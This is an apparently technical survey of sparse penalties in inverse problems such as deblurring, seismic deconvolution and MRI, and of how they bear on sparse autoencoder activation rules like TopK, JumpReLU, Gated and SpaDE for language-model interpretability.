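Engineers used sparse penalties long before anyone applied them to language models, because many instruments record a distorted or incomplete version of what their users want to see. Recovering the original is an inverse problem. We have data

$$y = Az + \text{noise}$$

and want the hidden signal $z$. The operator $A$ describes how the instrument turns the signal into data, and $y$ now stands for the whole measurement. Usually many signals fit the data. Sacchi (2006), in *Intro to Inverse Problems in Exploration Seismology*, gives a minimal example: one observation of the sum of two unknowns, which leaves their difference completely open. The prior has to settle what the data leave open.

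Replacing $y$ with $x$ and $A$ with $D$ gives the linear model behind sparse autoencoders. Unlike $A$, which is usually known from the physics, $D$ has to be learned.

### Deblurring photographs

For a blurred photograph, $A$ is convolution with a blur kernel, which replaces each pixel by a weighted average of its neighbours. The prior concerns gradients, the differences between adjacent pixels. Most are small, but edges produce a few very large ones. Krishnan and Fergus (2009), in *Fast Image Deconvolution using Hyper-Laplacian Priors*, model a gradient $g$ with a density proportional to $e^{-c|g|^\alpha}$. An exponent of 1 would be the Laplace prior, but real photographs typically call for $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 0.8, which means heavier tails. The MAP image minimises

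$$\tfrac12\|Az-y\|_2^2 + \lambda\sum_i |g_i|^\alpha ,$$

where the $g_i$ are the gradients of $z$. (Krishnan and Fergus attach the weight to the squared error, so their $\lambda$ is the reciprocal of this one.)

With $\alpha<1$ the problem isn't convex, and every pixel interacts with its neighbours through the blur. Krishnan and Fergus separate these two difficulties by giving each gradient a copy $w_i$ and minimising

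$$\tfrac12\|Az-y\|_2^2 + \lambda\sum_i\Big(\tfrac{\beta}{2}(g_i-w_i)^2+|w_i|^\alpha\Big).$$

With the copies fixed, the loss is quadratic in the image, and Fourier transforms find the minimum in one step. With the image fixed, each copy is a one-coefficient problem like those in the previous section, and the algorithm looks up the answer in a precomputed table. It then multiplies $\beta$ by $2\sqrt2$, which penalizes differences between the copies and the gradients more heavily, and repeats. Over six rounds, $\beta$ rises from 1 to 181. Each step is optimal given the other variables, but the whole procedure is not guaranteed to reach the global minimum.

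The test used seven photographs, a 19-by-19 kernel and 1% noise. The algorithms received a slightly wrong kernel, to imitate practice. The gain is the average improvement in signal-to-noise ratio over the blurred image:

| Prior on gradients | Solver | Gain (dB) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace (L1) | splitting | 8.58 | 0.75 |
| $\alpha = 2/3$ | splitting | 8.93 | 1.00 |
| $\alpha = 2/3$ | reweighted least squares | 7.98 | 354 |
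| $\alpha = 4/5$ | reweighted least squares | 8.48 | 354 |

A Gaussian prior gained 6.14 dB. Replacing it with L1 cut the squared error by about 43%, and moving to a heavier-tailed prior with $\alpha = 2/3$ cut it by a further 8%. But with $\alpha$ fixed at 2/3, the choice of solver changed the squared error by 20%. Someone who had compared L1 only with the older solver's result for $\alpha = 2/3$ would have concluded that the heavier tail increased the error. The older solver ran mostly on its default settings, so careful tuning might have narrowed the gap.

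These are also best-case figures, because Krishnan and Fergus tuned $\lambda$ for each method to give the highest signal-to-noise ratio. They could compute that ratio only because they had the sharp originals.

### Finding rock boundaries from echoes

A seismic survey sends a pulse into the ground and records the echoes. Boundaries between rock layers reflect part of the pulse, so the hidden signal is the reflectivity, a series that is large at boundaries and small elsewhere. $A$ is convolution with the pulse, which makes the echoes from nearby boundaries overlap.

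Sacchi and Ulrych introduced a Cauchy penalty to this field in 1995:

$$R(z)=\sum_i \log\!\big(1+z_i^2/\delta^2\big).$$

The usual solver is the reweighted least squares that appears in the deblurring table. The derivative of the penalty with respect to $z_i$ equals $q_i z_i$, with $q_i = 2/(\delta^2+z_i^2)$. If we compute the weights $q_i$ from the current estimate and hold them fixed, the problem becomes an ordinary quadratic one with the solution

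$$z = (A^\top A+\lambda Q)^{-1}A^\top y ,$$

where $Q$ is the diagonal matrix of weights. The new estimate gives new weights, and so on. For one coefficient with $A=\lambda=\delta=1$, the iterations settle at the Cauchy estimates tabulated in the previous section.

With these settings, a reflection of strength 10 keeps 98% of its size and one of strength 0.5 keeps a third. This is a drawback for geophysicists, because weak reflections can matter. *Experimental analysis and application of sparsity constrained deconvolution* compared the Cauchy penalty with a modified Cauchy penalty and the Huber function, which is quadratic near zero and linear further out. Success depended on how well the penalty matched the distribution of the reflectivity, and the modified Cauchy penalty was better at protecting weak reflections. *Simultaneous Sparse Deconvolution* (2022) identifies a weakness in the modified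 Cauchy penalty, which has no parameter for the number of coefficients that should be zero.

Sacchi applies the log penalty to the differences within a profile that has sharp steps. His plots show that the log penalty preserves the steps, which a quadratic penalty rounds off, but he gives no error figures for the comparison, so the gain is harder to quantify here than in deblurring.

### Shorter MRI scans with L1

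A magnetic resonance scanner measures an image's Fourier coefficients, and each one takes time. Measuring only some of them shortens the scan, and $A$ is then a Fourier transform with most of its rows missing. In *Sparse MRI*, Lustig, Donoho and Pauly (2007) filled in the missing information with an L1 penalty on the image's wavelet coefficients, which describe its detail at different positions and scales. They minimised the loss with conjugate gradients, a standard descent method, after slightly smoothing the absolute value at zero. The result was faster scans or finer resolution in brain images and angiograms (pictures of blood vessels), which can't be compared directly with the decibels in the deblurring test.

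L1 has the lightest tail of the three penalties, and it works well here largely because the experimenter chooses $A$. Leaving out Fourier coefficients at random spreads the errors thinly over the whole image, like noise, so the large wavelet coefficients stand out. Heavier tails are an option when data are very scarce. Krishnan and Fergus cite Chartrand, who used an $L_p$ penalty with $p<1$ instead of L1 to reconstruct MRI images from very few measurements.

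A sparse autoencoder offers no such control over $A$. Training determines the overlaps between its atoms, and two features with similar meanings may well have similar directions.

### Fitting a log penalty with repeated L1

Reweighted least squares never produces an exact zero under the Cauchy penalty. Candès, Wakin and Boyd (2008), in *Enhancing Sparsity by Reweighted ℓ1 Minimization*, reweighted absolute values instead of squares. Their target is the log-sum penalty $\sum_i\log(|z_i|+\epsilon)$, and the procedure is short:

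1. Set every weight $w_i$ to 1.
2. Minimise $\tfrac12\|y-Az\|_2^2+\lambda\sum_i w_i|z_i|$, which is convex.
3. Set $w_i = 1/(|z_i|+\epsilon)$ and return to step 2 until the code stops changing.

The new weight is the slope of the log-sum penalty at the current estimate. Because the logarithm is concave, the tangent at that point never falls below the penalty. Lowering the weighted L1 loss therefore lowers the log-sum loss by at least as much, so the log-sum loss never increases from one round to the next.

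For one coefficient with $\lambda=\epsilon=1$ and a data value of 3, the estimate is 2 in the first round and 2.67 in the second, then settles at about 2.73. The first estimate is the ordinary L1 answer, and later rounds undo most of its shrinkage. A data value of 0.5 gives zero in every round. In simulations by Candès and colleagues, this method recovered signals with more non-zero entries than plain L1 could from the same number of measurements.

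The method still ends in a local minimum that depends on where it starts. With $\epsilon=0.1$ and a data value of 2.5, a coefficient that starts at 1.5 converges to 2.03. With the penalty shifted to be zero at $z=0$, the loss at 2.03 is 3.17, slightly more than the 3.13 at $z=0$.

When a sparse autoencoder is trained by gradient descent, reweighting the L1 penalty at every step gives exactly the same gradient as the log-sum penalty, provided the weights are computed from the current code and treated as constants when differentiating. Holding the weights fixed for many steps would be a different algorithm, but it would require storing a weight for every latent on every activation.

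### Priors built from Gaussians of random width

Many heavy-tailed priors can be constructed by drawing a variance $v_i$ at random, then drawing $z_i$ from a Gaussian with mean zero and that variance. Statisticians call the result a scale mixture of Gaussians. Exponentially distributed variances give the Laplace prior, and inverse-gamma variances can give the Cauchy prior.

The construction makes shrinkage easy to read. If the noise has variance 1 and we observe one coefficient directly as $y$, then the best estimate for a known variance is

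$$\mathbb E[z\mid y,v] = (1-\kappa)\,y,\qquad \kappa=\frac{1}{1+v}.$$

The shrinkage fraction $\kappa$ is near 1 for a coefficient that should vanish and near 0 for one that should stay unchanged. An ideal sparse prior would make $\kappa$ likely to be close to 0 or 1. Under a Laplace prior of scale 1, $\kappa$ is below 0.1 with probability 1% and above 0.9 with probability 5%, so nearly all coefficients have a $\kappa$ between those values.

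In *The horseshoe estimator for sparse signals*, Carvalho, Polson and Scott (2010) proposed a prior that favours values of $\kappa$ near 0 and 1. The standard deviation $\sqrt{v_i}$ follows a half-Cauchy distribution, the positive half of a Cauchy. When the half-Cauchy's scale is 1, $\kappa$ has a 20% probability of being below 0.1 and the same probability of being above 0.9. The prior is named after the density of $\kappa$, which is shaped like a horseshoe. In practice, a second, shared scale sets how sparse the whole code should be.

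The horseshoe cannot serve as a penalty, however, because its density is infinite at $z=0$, which makes the MAP estimate zero for any data. The posterior mean avoids this problem, but computing it requires averaging over many possible codes.

Sparse Bayesian learning, which Tipping introduced in 2001, takes a middle course. It treats the variances as unknown constants and chooses the ones that make the data most probable after averaging over all codes. For a single coefficient and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the data follow a Gaussian with variance $v+\sigma^2$, so the best choice is

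$$\hat v=\max(y^2-\sigma^2,\,0),$$

and the estimate is $y-\sigma^2/y$ when $|y|>\sigma$ and zero otherwise. At $\sigma=1$, data values of 0.5, 3 and 10 become 0, 2.67 and 9.90. That is an exact zero for weak data and little shrinkage for strong data, even though each coefficient has a Gaussian prior.

With many atoms, the method minimises

$$\tfrac12\,y^\top C^{-1}y+\tfrac12\log\det C,\qquad C=\sigma^2 I+AVA^\top,$$

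where $V$ is the diagonal matrix of variances. The determinant accounts for overlaps between atoms, which separate penalties on the coefficients ignore. The price is a $d\times d$ matrix calculation for each activation and each iteration. For $d=768$ a direct inversion takes several hundred million operations, far too many for billions of activations.

In Bayesian inversion, the prior's tail also determines whether sharp jumps remain as the grid gets finer. If a profile is a sum of independent Laplace steps with a fixed total variance, it approaches a Gaussian random walk as the steps become smaller and more numerous, and the jumps disappear. A sum of independent Cauchy steps is still Cauchy, so jumps remain at every resolution. Besov priors put distributions such as the Laplace on wavelet coefficients instead of on steps, with a scale that depends on the level of detail.

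### When the blur is unknown too

When a camera shakes, both the sharp image and the blur kernel are unknown. Minimising the same loss over both fails, and *Understanding and evaluating blind deconvolution algorithms* (Levin, Weiss and colleagues, 2009) explains why.

One reason is the same rescaling loophole that sparse autoencoders close by fixing the length of their atoms. Deblurring methods usually close it by making the kernel's entries sum to 1, so that blurring preserves brightness. The main problem remains, because a kernel that does nothing, paired with the blurry photograph itself, also fits the data perfectly. The choice between this answer and the true one then depends only on the penalty, which is often lower for the blurry image.

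A small example shows when. Take the kernel $(\tfrac14,\tfrac12,\tfrac14)$ and apply it to one row of pixels. The table gives the penalty $\sum_i|g_i|^\alpha$ before and after blurring:

| Sharp signal | Sharp, any $\alpha$ | Blurred, $\alpha=0.5$ | Blurred, $\alpha=0.8$ | Blurred, $\alpha=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1.71 | 1.23 | 1 |
| One pixel at 1, the rest 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.32 | 1 |

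Blurring spreads each gradient over more pixels, which raises the penalty for $\alpha<1$, but it also reduces contrast, which lowers the penalty. The increase is larger at a step, while the decrease is larger at a bright pixel once $\alpha$ exceeds 0.5, and photographs contain more fine texture than clean steps. When Levin and colleagues blurred a photograph and used $\alpha=0.5$, the sharp version had the lower penalty in 3% of 15-by-15-pixel windows, 1% of 25-by-25 windows and none of the 45-by-45 windows.

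A more accurate prior doesn't solve this problem, which Levin and colleagues point out persists even for images drawn from the prior itself, because the single most probable image is completely flat. Nguyen, Pauwels and Weiss (2025), in *How Diffusion Prior Landscapes Shape the Posterior in Blind Deconvolution*, repeated the test with diffusion models, neural networks that learn to generate images by removing noise and can also estimate how probable an image is. Across 100 images and four kinds of blur, the models assigned higher probability to blurrier images. They also found many local minima that correspond to realistic images, which gradient descent can reach from a good starting point. The useful answer is one of these local minima, because a solver that reliably found the global minimum would return the blurry photograph.

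Levin and colleagues recommend estimating the kernel alone, after averaging over all possible images. The simplest case has a single number, $y=kz+n$, with $z$ and $n$ Gaussian with variances $\sigma^2$ and $\eta^2$. The joint MAP estimate sends $z$ to zero and $k$ to infinity. After averaging over $z$, the data have variance $k^2\sigma^2+\eta^2$, and the most probable kernel satisfies

$$k^2=\max\!\Big(\frac{y^2-\eta^2}{\sigma^2},\,0\Big).$$

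This is the sparse Bayesian learning formula with $k^2\sigma^2$ in place of $v$. The average favors kernels for which many images fit the data. For a given tolerance, the range of values of $z$ that fit the data has a width proportional to $1/k$, so almost no values fit when $k$ is very large. Lewicki and Olshausen's volume term corrects sparse coding in the same way.

The approach also benefits from more data. A larger photograph has more unknown pixels, but the kernel stays the same size. Levin and colleagues prove that the estimated kernel approaches the true one as the image grows, if the image comes from the assumed prior. The joint estimate fails no matter how large the image is.

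They checked this on 1,000 short signals blurred with a filter 5 samples wide. Averaging gave the right width, even with a Gaussian prior that describes images badly, while joint MAP chose a width of 1, meaning no blur. On 32 real photographs, an approximate averaging method by Fergus and colleagues clearly did best. In the one example the paper shows in detail, its error was 1.7 times the error with the true kernel, compared with 15.2 times for joint MAP. With a Gaussian prior, the same method's error was 18.6 times as large, worse than joint MAP, so a good estimator doesn't always make up for a poor prior.

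In *Revisiting Bayesian Blind Deconvolution*, Wipf and Zhang (2014) later questioned why the approximate methods work. They showed that these methods are equivalent to MAP estimation with an unusual penalty that couples the image, the kernel and the noise level. On their account, the best image prior for deblurring need not match the statistics of real images.

### Learning the inverse from examples

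A newer approach avoids estimating the operator by training on pairs of clean signals and corrupted data. *Variational Sparse Paired Autoencoders (vsPAIR) for Inverse Problems and Uncertainty Quantification* (Solomon, Leburu and Chung, 2026) trains one autoencoder on the clean signals and another on the corrupted data, along with a map from the data code to the signal code. The signal code is sparse, and each latent in it has some probability of being exactly zero and otherwise follows a Gaussian. Sampling several signal codes for the same data shows where the reconstruction is uncertain.

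They tested it on handwritten digits with ten randomly placed patches erased. Reconstruction from a single sampled code had a mean squared error of 0.0762, compared with 0.0576 for a version without sparsity or randomness. Averaging 30 samples lowered the error to 0.0643, but a dense probabilistic version reached 0.0539 with the same averaging. Sparsity therefore reduced accuracy in this test. The predicted uncertainty rose with the actual error but was about ten times too small.

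The clean signals seem to have made the latents more stable. vsPAIR used 39 of its 784 latents on average, and 11.5 of them were active in all 30 samples. A sparse model that mapped corrupted data directly to the clean image, without a separate encoder for clean images, used 24, of which only 2.6 were active in all 30. The two models differ in L0 as well as in architecture, so the comparison is imperfect, but the difference is large. In a simpler test with a two-dimensional hidden signal, vsPAIR found two active latents, though Solomon and colleagues warn that a stronger sparsity constraint can quickly merge them into one.

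### When the operator is a learned dictionary

Training a sparse autoencoder resembles blind deconvolution, since it adjusts the dictionary and the codes together to minimise one loss. The closest equivalent to the no-blur solution is a dictionary whose atoms are the coordinate axes in both directions, so that the code just copies the activation. This reconstructs everything perfectly, but the L1 penalty is high. If a feature of strength 1 is spread evenly over 768 entries, the copied code has an L1 norm of $\sqrt{768}\approx 27.7$, compared with 1 for a code that uses an atom in the feature's own direction.

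The analogy fails here because the constraints and the penalized quantities differ. A blur kernel that sums to 1 takes an average, which reduces contrast, whereas an atom of length 1 does not. Deblurring penalizes gradients, while a sparse autoencoder penalizes the coefficients themselves. In the example of the single bright pixel, if we give the kernel unit length and apply L1 to the pixel values, the penalty is 0.61 for the true answer and 1 for the no-blur answer.

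But the joint loss can also be lower for a wrong dictionary in another way. Suppose that two features with perpendicular directions are both active at strength 1. With one atom for each, the L1 penalty is 2. A single atom pointing halfway between them reconstructs the same activation with a coefficient of $\sqrt2$, for a penalty of 1.41. A more concave penalty increases this advantage. With $|z|^{1/2}$ the penalties are 2 and 1.19, and with a count of nonzero coefficients they are 2 and 1. Lowering the exponent therefore favors the wrong answer here, although it favors the true one in blind deblurring. If the dictionary has a spare atom, training can add the merged direction without replacing an existing atom, so the risk should grow with the size of the dictionary and with how often features occur together.

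Averaging over codes would in principle remove this bias too, but the proof for blur kernels requires a correct prior, and features that occur together violate the independence that the usual prior assumes. The amount of data per parameter also differs. The blur kernels in the test were at most 25 pixels across, and every part of the photograph carries information about them. A dictionary with 32,768 atoms in 768 dimensions has 25 million entries. A billion activations are plenty on average, but a feature that fires once in ten million tokens appears in only about 100 of them, and all 768 entries of its atom must be estimated from those.

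In the deblurring results, changing the solver mattered more than changing from L1 to a heavier-tailed prior. A sparse autoencoder's encoder is its solver, so a new penalty may seem to fail only because the encoder is weak. A fair test would compute codes under both penalties with the same strong solver, preferably starting with the same dictionary.

Choosing $\lambda$ is harder for a sparse autoencoder than in any of the three applications. Krishnan and Fergus could tune it against the sharp originals. Sacchi describes two methods that don't need the true signal. The first is to plot the size of the solution against the misfit for many values of $\lambda$ and choose a compromise. The second is to raise $\lambda$ until the misfit matches the known noise level. Both methods treat $A$ as fixed. In a sparse autoencoder, each $\lambda$ produces a different dictionary, and the "noise" includes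 any feature the dictionary has missed, so there is no independent noise level to match.

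## Choosing an activation rule: TopK, JumpReLU and gates

For each activation, the encoder first computes one number per latent,

$$v = W_e x + b_e ,$$

and an activation rule then turns this vector of pre-activations into a code. ReLU keeps every positive entry, which causes trouble when atoms overlap. Suppose a latent's pre-activation is about 3 when its feature is present, but anywhere from $-0.5$ to 0.8 when it is absent, because other features leak in. ReLU lets the small positive values through, so the latent often fires without its feature. Lowering the offset by 0.8 silences these false alarms, but it also cuts the true value from 3 to 2.2. Gates, learned thresholds and rankings break this link between the threshold and shrinkage.

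### Gates and learned thresholds

In 2024 Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, divided the encoder into a gate $g$ and a magnitude $m$:

$$g = W_g(x-b_d)+b_g,\qquad m = W_m(x-b_d)+b_m,$$

$$z_i = \begin{cases}\max(m_i,0) & \text{if } g_i>0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The training loss has three terms:

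$$\tfrac12\|x-\hat x(z)\|_2^2+\lambda\sum_i \max(g_i,0)+\tfrac12\big\|x-\hat x_{\text{frozen}}\big(\max(g,0)\big)\big\|_2^2 .$$

The first term fits the magnitudes without penalizing their size. It sends no gradient through the gate's decision because of the step at $g_i=0$. The gate learns from the other two terms, which together are an ordinary L1 loss for reconstructing the activation from the positive gate values alone. L1 still shrinks $g$, but only the sign of each gate value affects the final code. The third term uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so it can't train the dictionary to fit the shrunken values.

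To avoid doubling the encoder's size, each row of $W_m$ is the matching row of $W_g$ multiplied by a learned positive factor $e^{r_i}$. The gate and the magnitude then depend on the same projection of the activation, and the gate opens exactly when $m_i$ exceeds

$$\theta_i = b_{m,i}-e^{r_i}b_{g,i}.$$

JumpReLU makes this threshold an explicit parameter. A latent outputs $v_i$ if $v_i>\theta_i$ and zero otherwise. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) trained JumpReLU autoencoders with the count penalty, minimising $\tfrac12\|x-\hat x\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_0$.

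The difficulty is how to train the thresholds. For a single activation, a small change in $\theta_i$ usually changes nothing, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. But the average loss over many activations does change smoothly. Raising $\theta_i$ slightly switches the latent off on tokens where $v_i$ was just above it. Each such token saves $\lambda$ and adds some reconstruction error $\Delta_i$, which gives

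$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb E[\text{loss}]}{\partial\theta_i}=p_i(\theta_i)\,\Big(\mathbb E[\Delta_i\mid v_i=\theta_i]-\lambda\Big),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability density of the pre-activation. The threshold stops moving when a latent that only just fires reduces the error by $\lambda$ on average. With perpendicular atoms and an encoder that projects onto them, $\Delta_i=\theta_i^2/2$. The threshold is then $\sqrt{2\lambda}$, the same as for hard thresholding.

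A straight-through estimator computes this gradient from a batch. The forward pass uses the real jump, and the backward pass replaces its derivative with an artificial one. Within a window of width $\varepsilon$ around the threshold, the estimator sets the derivative with respect to $\theta_i$ to $-1/\varepsilon$ for the count and $-\theta_i/\varepsilon$ for the output. Outside the window, it sets both to zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues show that averaging these values over a batch is a standard way of estimating the density in the formula above. They use $\varepsilon=0.001$, with activations scaled to a mean squared length of 1. If the density at the threshold is 0.5, a batch of 4,096 tokens has only about two pre-activations in the window. A wider window would include more but would also bias the estimate.

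In this scheme, the count penalty trains only the thresholds, and only the reconstruction loss trains the other parameters. In Anthropic's version, which uses the tanh penalty, the straight-through gradient reaches all parameters, according to the company's Transformer Circuits Thread. That version also adds a loss term that pushes up pre-activations that are below their threshold.

### Keeping the largest entries

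TopK keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations of each token and sets the rest to zero. In the version by Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*,

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_e(x-b_d)\big),$$

and the main loss is just the squared reconstruction error, with no $\lambda$ to tune. Their code also applies a ReLU, but this rarely matters because the $k$ largest values are almost always positive.

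A latent that never ranks among the top $k$ receives no gradient and can stay dead. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died in Gao and colleagues' tests. To prevent this, they initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and add an auxiliary loss that trains the strongest dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error. With both measures, only 7% of latents were dead in their largest model, a 16-million-latent autoencoder trained on GPT-4 activations.

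TopK gives every token the same number of latents, $k$, however simple or complicated the token is. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) relaxes this by keeping the $n\times k$ largest pre-activations across a whole batch of $n$ tokens. The average is still $k$, but individual tokens in the paper's test used anywhere from one latent to more than 80. Many of the tokens with few latents were start-of-text markers, which carry little information.

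BatchTopK makes a token's code depend on the other tokens in the batch, which is inconvenient at inference. Bussmann and colleagues therefore switch to a fixed threshold at inference: the smallest activation kept in each batch, averaged over several training batches. This turns BatchTopK into a JumpReLU encoder with one threshold shared by all latents.

The table shows the result of applying each rule to the pre-activations of two tokens, which form the batch. TopK and BatchTopK both use $k=2$ so that their columns are comparable. The Gated encoder has a gate offset of $-1$ and a magnitude offset of 0.1, with both factors equal to 1.

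| Rule | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-activations | 3.0, 1.2, 0.8, 0.3, −0.5 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.2, −0.1, −0.3 |
| ReLU | 3.0, 1.2, 0.8, 0.3, 0 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.2, 0, 0 |
| ReLU, offset lowered by 1 | 2.0, 0.2, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Gated | 3.1, 1.3, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 1 | 3.0, 1.2, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| TopK | 3.0, 1.2, 0, 0, 0 | 0.9, 0.7, 0, 0, 0 |
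| BatchTopK | 3.0, 1.2, 0.8, 0, 0 | 0.9, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Lowering ReLU's offset by 1 makes it select the same latents as JumpReLU, but also reduces the 1.2 to 0.2. BatchTopK keeps one more latent for the first token and only one, instead of two, for the second, because the first token's 0.8 is larger than the second token's 0.7.

### How far each rule corresponds to a prior

ReLU with L1 has the clearest probabilistic reading, as an approximation to MAP estimation under an exponential prior. The count penalty used with JumpReLU is harder to interpret. The matching density, $e^{-\lambda\|z\|_0/\sigma^2}$, stays constant however large a coefficient becomes, so it doesn't integrate to a finite number. One repair is to assume that each coefficient is zero with probability $1-p$ and otherwise uniform between 0 and some maximum $M$. This gives

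$$\frac{\lambda}{\sigma^2}=\ln\frac{M(1-p)}{p}.$$

But the formula compares a probability at zero with a probability density everywhere else, so the answer depends on the coefficients' units. For $p=0.001$ and $M=10$, it is 9.2. Expressing the same coefficients in units a hundred times smaller raises $M$ to 1,000 and the answer to 13.8, although the belief hasn't changed.

TopK is a constraint that allows any code with at most $k$ active latents. Lubana and colleagues rewrite it as a prior with a separate multiplier $\lambda$ for every activation. The algebra is valid, but a prior has to be fixed before the activation is seen, and this multiplier depends on the activation. BatchTopK is closer to a true prior because all activations in a batch share one multiplier. Their derivation treats the whole dataset as a single batch, which makes the codes independent draws. In a real batch the codes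 aren't quite independent, since a token with many large pre-activations leaves fewer active latents for the other tokens.

In Gated autoencoders, the L1 penalty applies to the gate values but not to the final coefficients, so the loss doesn't specify a prior on the code.

### Where each latent can fire

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, ask what each rule assumes about the activations instead. They describe activation rules as projections, meaning that the output is the point closest to $v$ within some permitted set. For ReLU, the set contains all vectors without negative entries. For TopK, it contains the non-negative vectors with at most $k$ non-zero entries. JumpReLU combines two projections:

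$$\mathrm{ReLU}(v_i-\theta_i)+\theta_i\,H(v_i-\theta_i).$$

The step function $H$ is 1 for positive inputs and 0 otherwise. This is the same as adding ½ to the input and rounding to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer.

The projection determines where in activation space a latent fires. With ReLU, latent $i$ fires where $w_i^\top x+b_i>0$, which is a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary). The JumpReLU threshold moves the boundary but keeps it flat. For one latent to detect one concept (a group of activations with the same meaning), a flat boundary must separate that concept from all the others.

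A TopK latent fires when fewer than $k$ other latents have larger pre-activations. In Gao and colleagues' version, doubling $x-b_d$ doubles every pre-activation and leaves the ranking unchanged. Whether a latent fires therefore depends only on the direction of $x-b_d$, and the region where it fires is a union of pyramids that widen outward from $b_d$. TopK thus assumes that concepts differ in angle. It also assumes that they have the same dimension, since it uses the same number of latents for a concept that varies along two directions as for one that varies along sixty.

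Both assumptions may fail in real models. Hindupur and colleagues cite work on features whose meaning depends on their magnitude. They also cite work on days of the week, which lie on a circle in a two-dimensional subspace, whereas truth seems to occupy a single direction.

They tested the first assumption on clusters of points in a plane, where only the clusters far from the origin were linearly separable. ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 score of 1 on a separable cluster, but no more than 0.5 on a non-separable one. TopK's scores on the two clusters were similar and fairly low, though its best single latent captured the separable cluster quite well.

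The test of the second assumption used five clusters in 128 dimensions, with intrinsic dimensions of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ was larger than the cluster's dimension. For the 6-dimensional cluster, it reached 80% after $k=8$. ReLU and JumpReLU used more latents for the higher-dimensional clusters, and reached 80% for nearly all of them at almost every setting.

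The first of these tests is harder than typical activations would be. In a plane, a few neighbours can surround a cluster, but in 768 dimensions a flat boundary can separate any one cluster from the rest, given up to 769 sufficiently tight clusters in general position. A larger space doesn't remove the problem with unequal dimensions in the same way, because it can also contain larger differences in dimension.

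Hindupur and colleagues also trained small language models on sentences from an artificial grammar and used parts of speech as the concepts. TopK needed a different $k$ for each part of speech to reduce the error to 5%. ReLU and JumpReLU had lower F1 scores than the design proposed in the paper, and the best L0 varied between concepts.

### SpaDE

That design is SpaDE, short for Sparsemax Distance Encoder. Each latent has a prototype $W_i$, a point in activation space. The encoder computes the squared distance from the activation to every prototype, multiplies by $-\beta$, and projects the result onto the set of non-negative vectors whose entries sum to 1:

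$$z=\mathrm{Sparsemax}\big(-\beta\|x-W_i\|_2^2\big)_i .$$

The projection subtracts one constant from all entries and sets negative results to zero, choosing the constant so that the remainder sums to 1. With $\beta=1$ and squared distances of 0.2, 0.5 and 2.0, the code is $(0.65, 0.35, 0)$. With distances of 0.1, 1.5 and 2.0, it is $(1,0,0)$. The number of active latents therefore depends on how many prototypes are nearby. Each latent fires in a region that may be bounded or unbounded and whose shape depends partly on neighbouring prototypes. The training penalty, $\sum_i z_i\|x-W_i\|_2^2$, pulls active prototypes toward the data.

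The distances are closer to ordinary encoder pre-activations than they appear. Adding the same number to every input of sparsemax doesn't change its output, so $\|x\|_2^2$ drops out and leaves $2\beta W_i^\top x-\beta\|W_i\|_2^2$, a linear pre-activation with an offset set by the norm of $W_i$. The flexible regions come from competition between latents, combined with offsets that put the boundaries in useful places.

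SpaDE's best latents scored 1.0 on both clusters in the plane and on parts of speech. In one setting, its L0 closely matched the dimensions of the five clusters. On activations from the vision model DINOv2 for ten classes of photographs, its best latents had the highest F1 score in every class and a perfect score in some, including tench and French horn.

However, the vision test used only 200 latents for 768-dimensional activations, so it didn't test an overcomplete dictionary. The concepts in these experiments were also mutually exclusive, as Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge. This suits SpaDE, whose coefficients always sum to 1. An activation that contains two features, each at strength 1, therefore cannot have the code $(1,1)$, and doubling both strengths cannot double the code. SpaDE relaxes both assumptions, but its fixed total is itself a strong assumption when features add up, as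 they do in superposition. Hindupur and colleagues also warn that SpaDE can split concepts too finely.

### Several latents for one concept

A half-space is a severe limit only if a single latent has to represent a concept alone. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, define a concept as a set of data points and work out the conditions for separating it from the other points. These conditions use the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains a set of points.

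A single ReLU latent can separate a concept from all other data if and only if the concept's convex hull doesn't touch the convex hull of that other data. A cluster surrounded by others fails this condition, but it can be separated by requiring several latents to fire together, since each can exclude different neighbours. This only requires that no other data lie inside or on the edge of the concept's hull. A ring-shaped concept with another cluster at its centre still fails, however many latents must fire together. These theorems describe what ReLU latents can represent with suitable parameters, which training may not find.

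In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with a surrounded cluster, the best single ReLU latent had an F1 score of 0.405, while seven firing together reached 0.887. TopK's score rose from 0.441 with one latent to 0.958 with three. They then tested ten classes of photographs and five levels of review ratings. The best ReLU result needed more than one latent for 13 of these 15 concepts. For 12 of the 15, a single TopK latent gave the best result from either architecture.

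Competition can thus make individual TopK latents more selective, but it also makes them harder to interpret in isolation. For example, in a TopK dictionary for Google's language model Gemma 2 2B, Zhang and colleagues found a latent that responded roughly to words with an "s" near the start but missed 682 tokens beginning with "s". On 306 of these, a latent for the fragment "st" fired instead. The first latent usually had a positive pre-activation on the tokens it missed, but other latents outranked it.

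### The first comparisons, from 2024

The original papers compared the rules mainly by how well they reconstructed activations at a given L0. Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested gated autoencoders on models of up to 7 billion parameters and gave the ReLU baseline a 50% larger dictionary to equalise training compute. The gated autoencoders matched the baseline's reconstruction with about half as many active latents. Human raters judged the gated latents slightly more interpretable, by 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 2, but the difference was not statistically significant.

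Gao and colleagues reported that TopK reconstructed better than ReLU at the same L0, and that the gap grew with dictionary size. They found that TopK reconstructed about as well as Gated. When they substituted the reconstructions into GPT-2 small, TopK preserved the model's predictions better than both ReLU and Gated.

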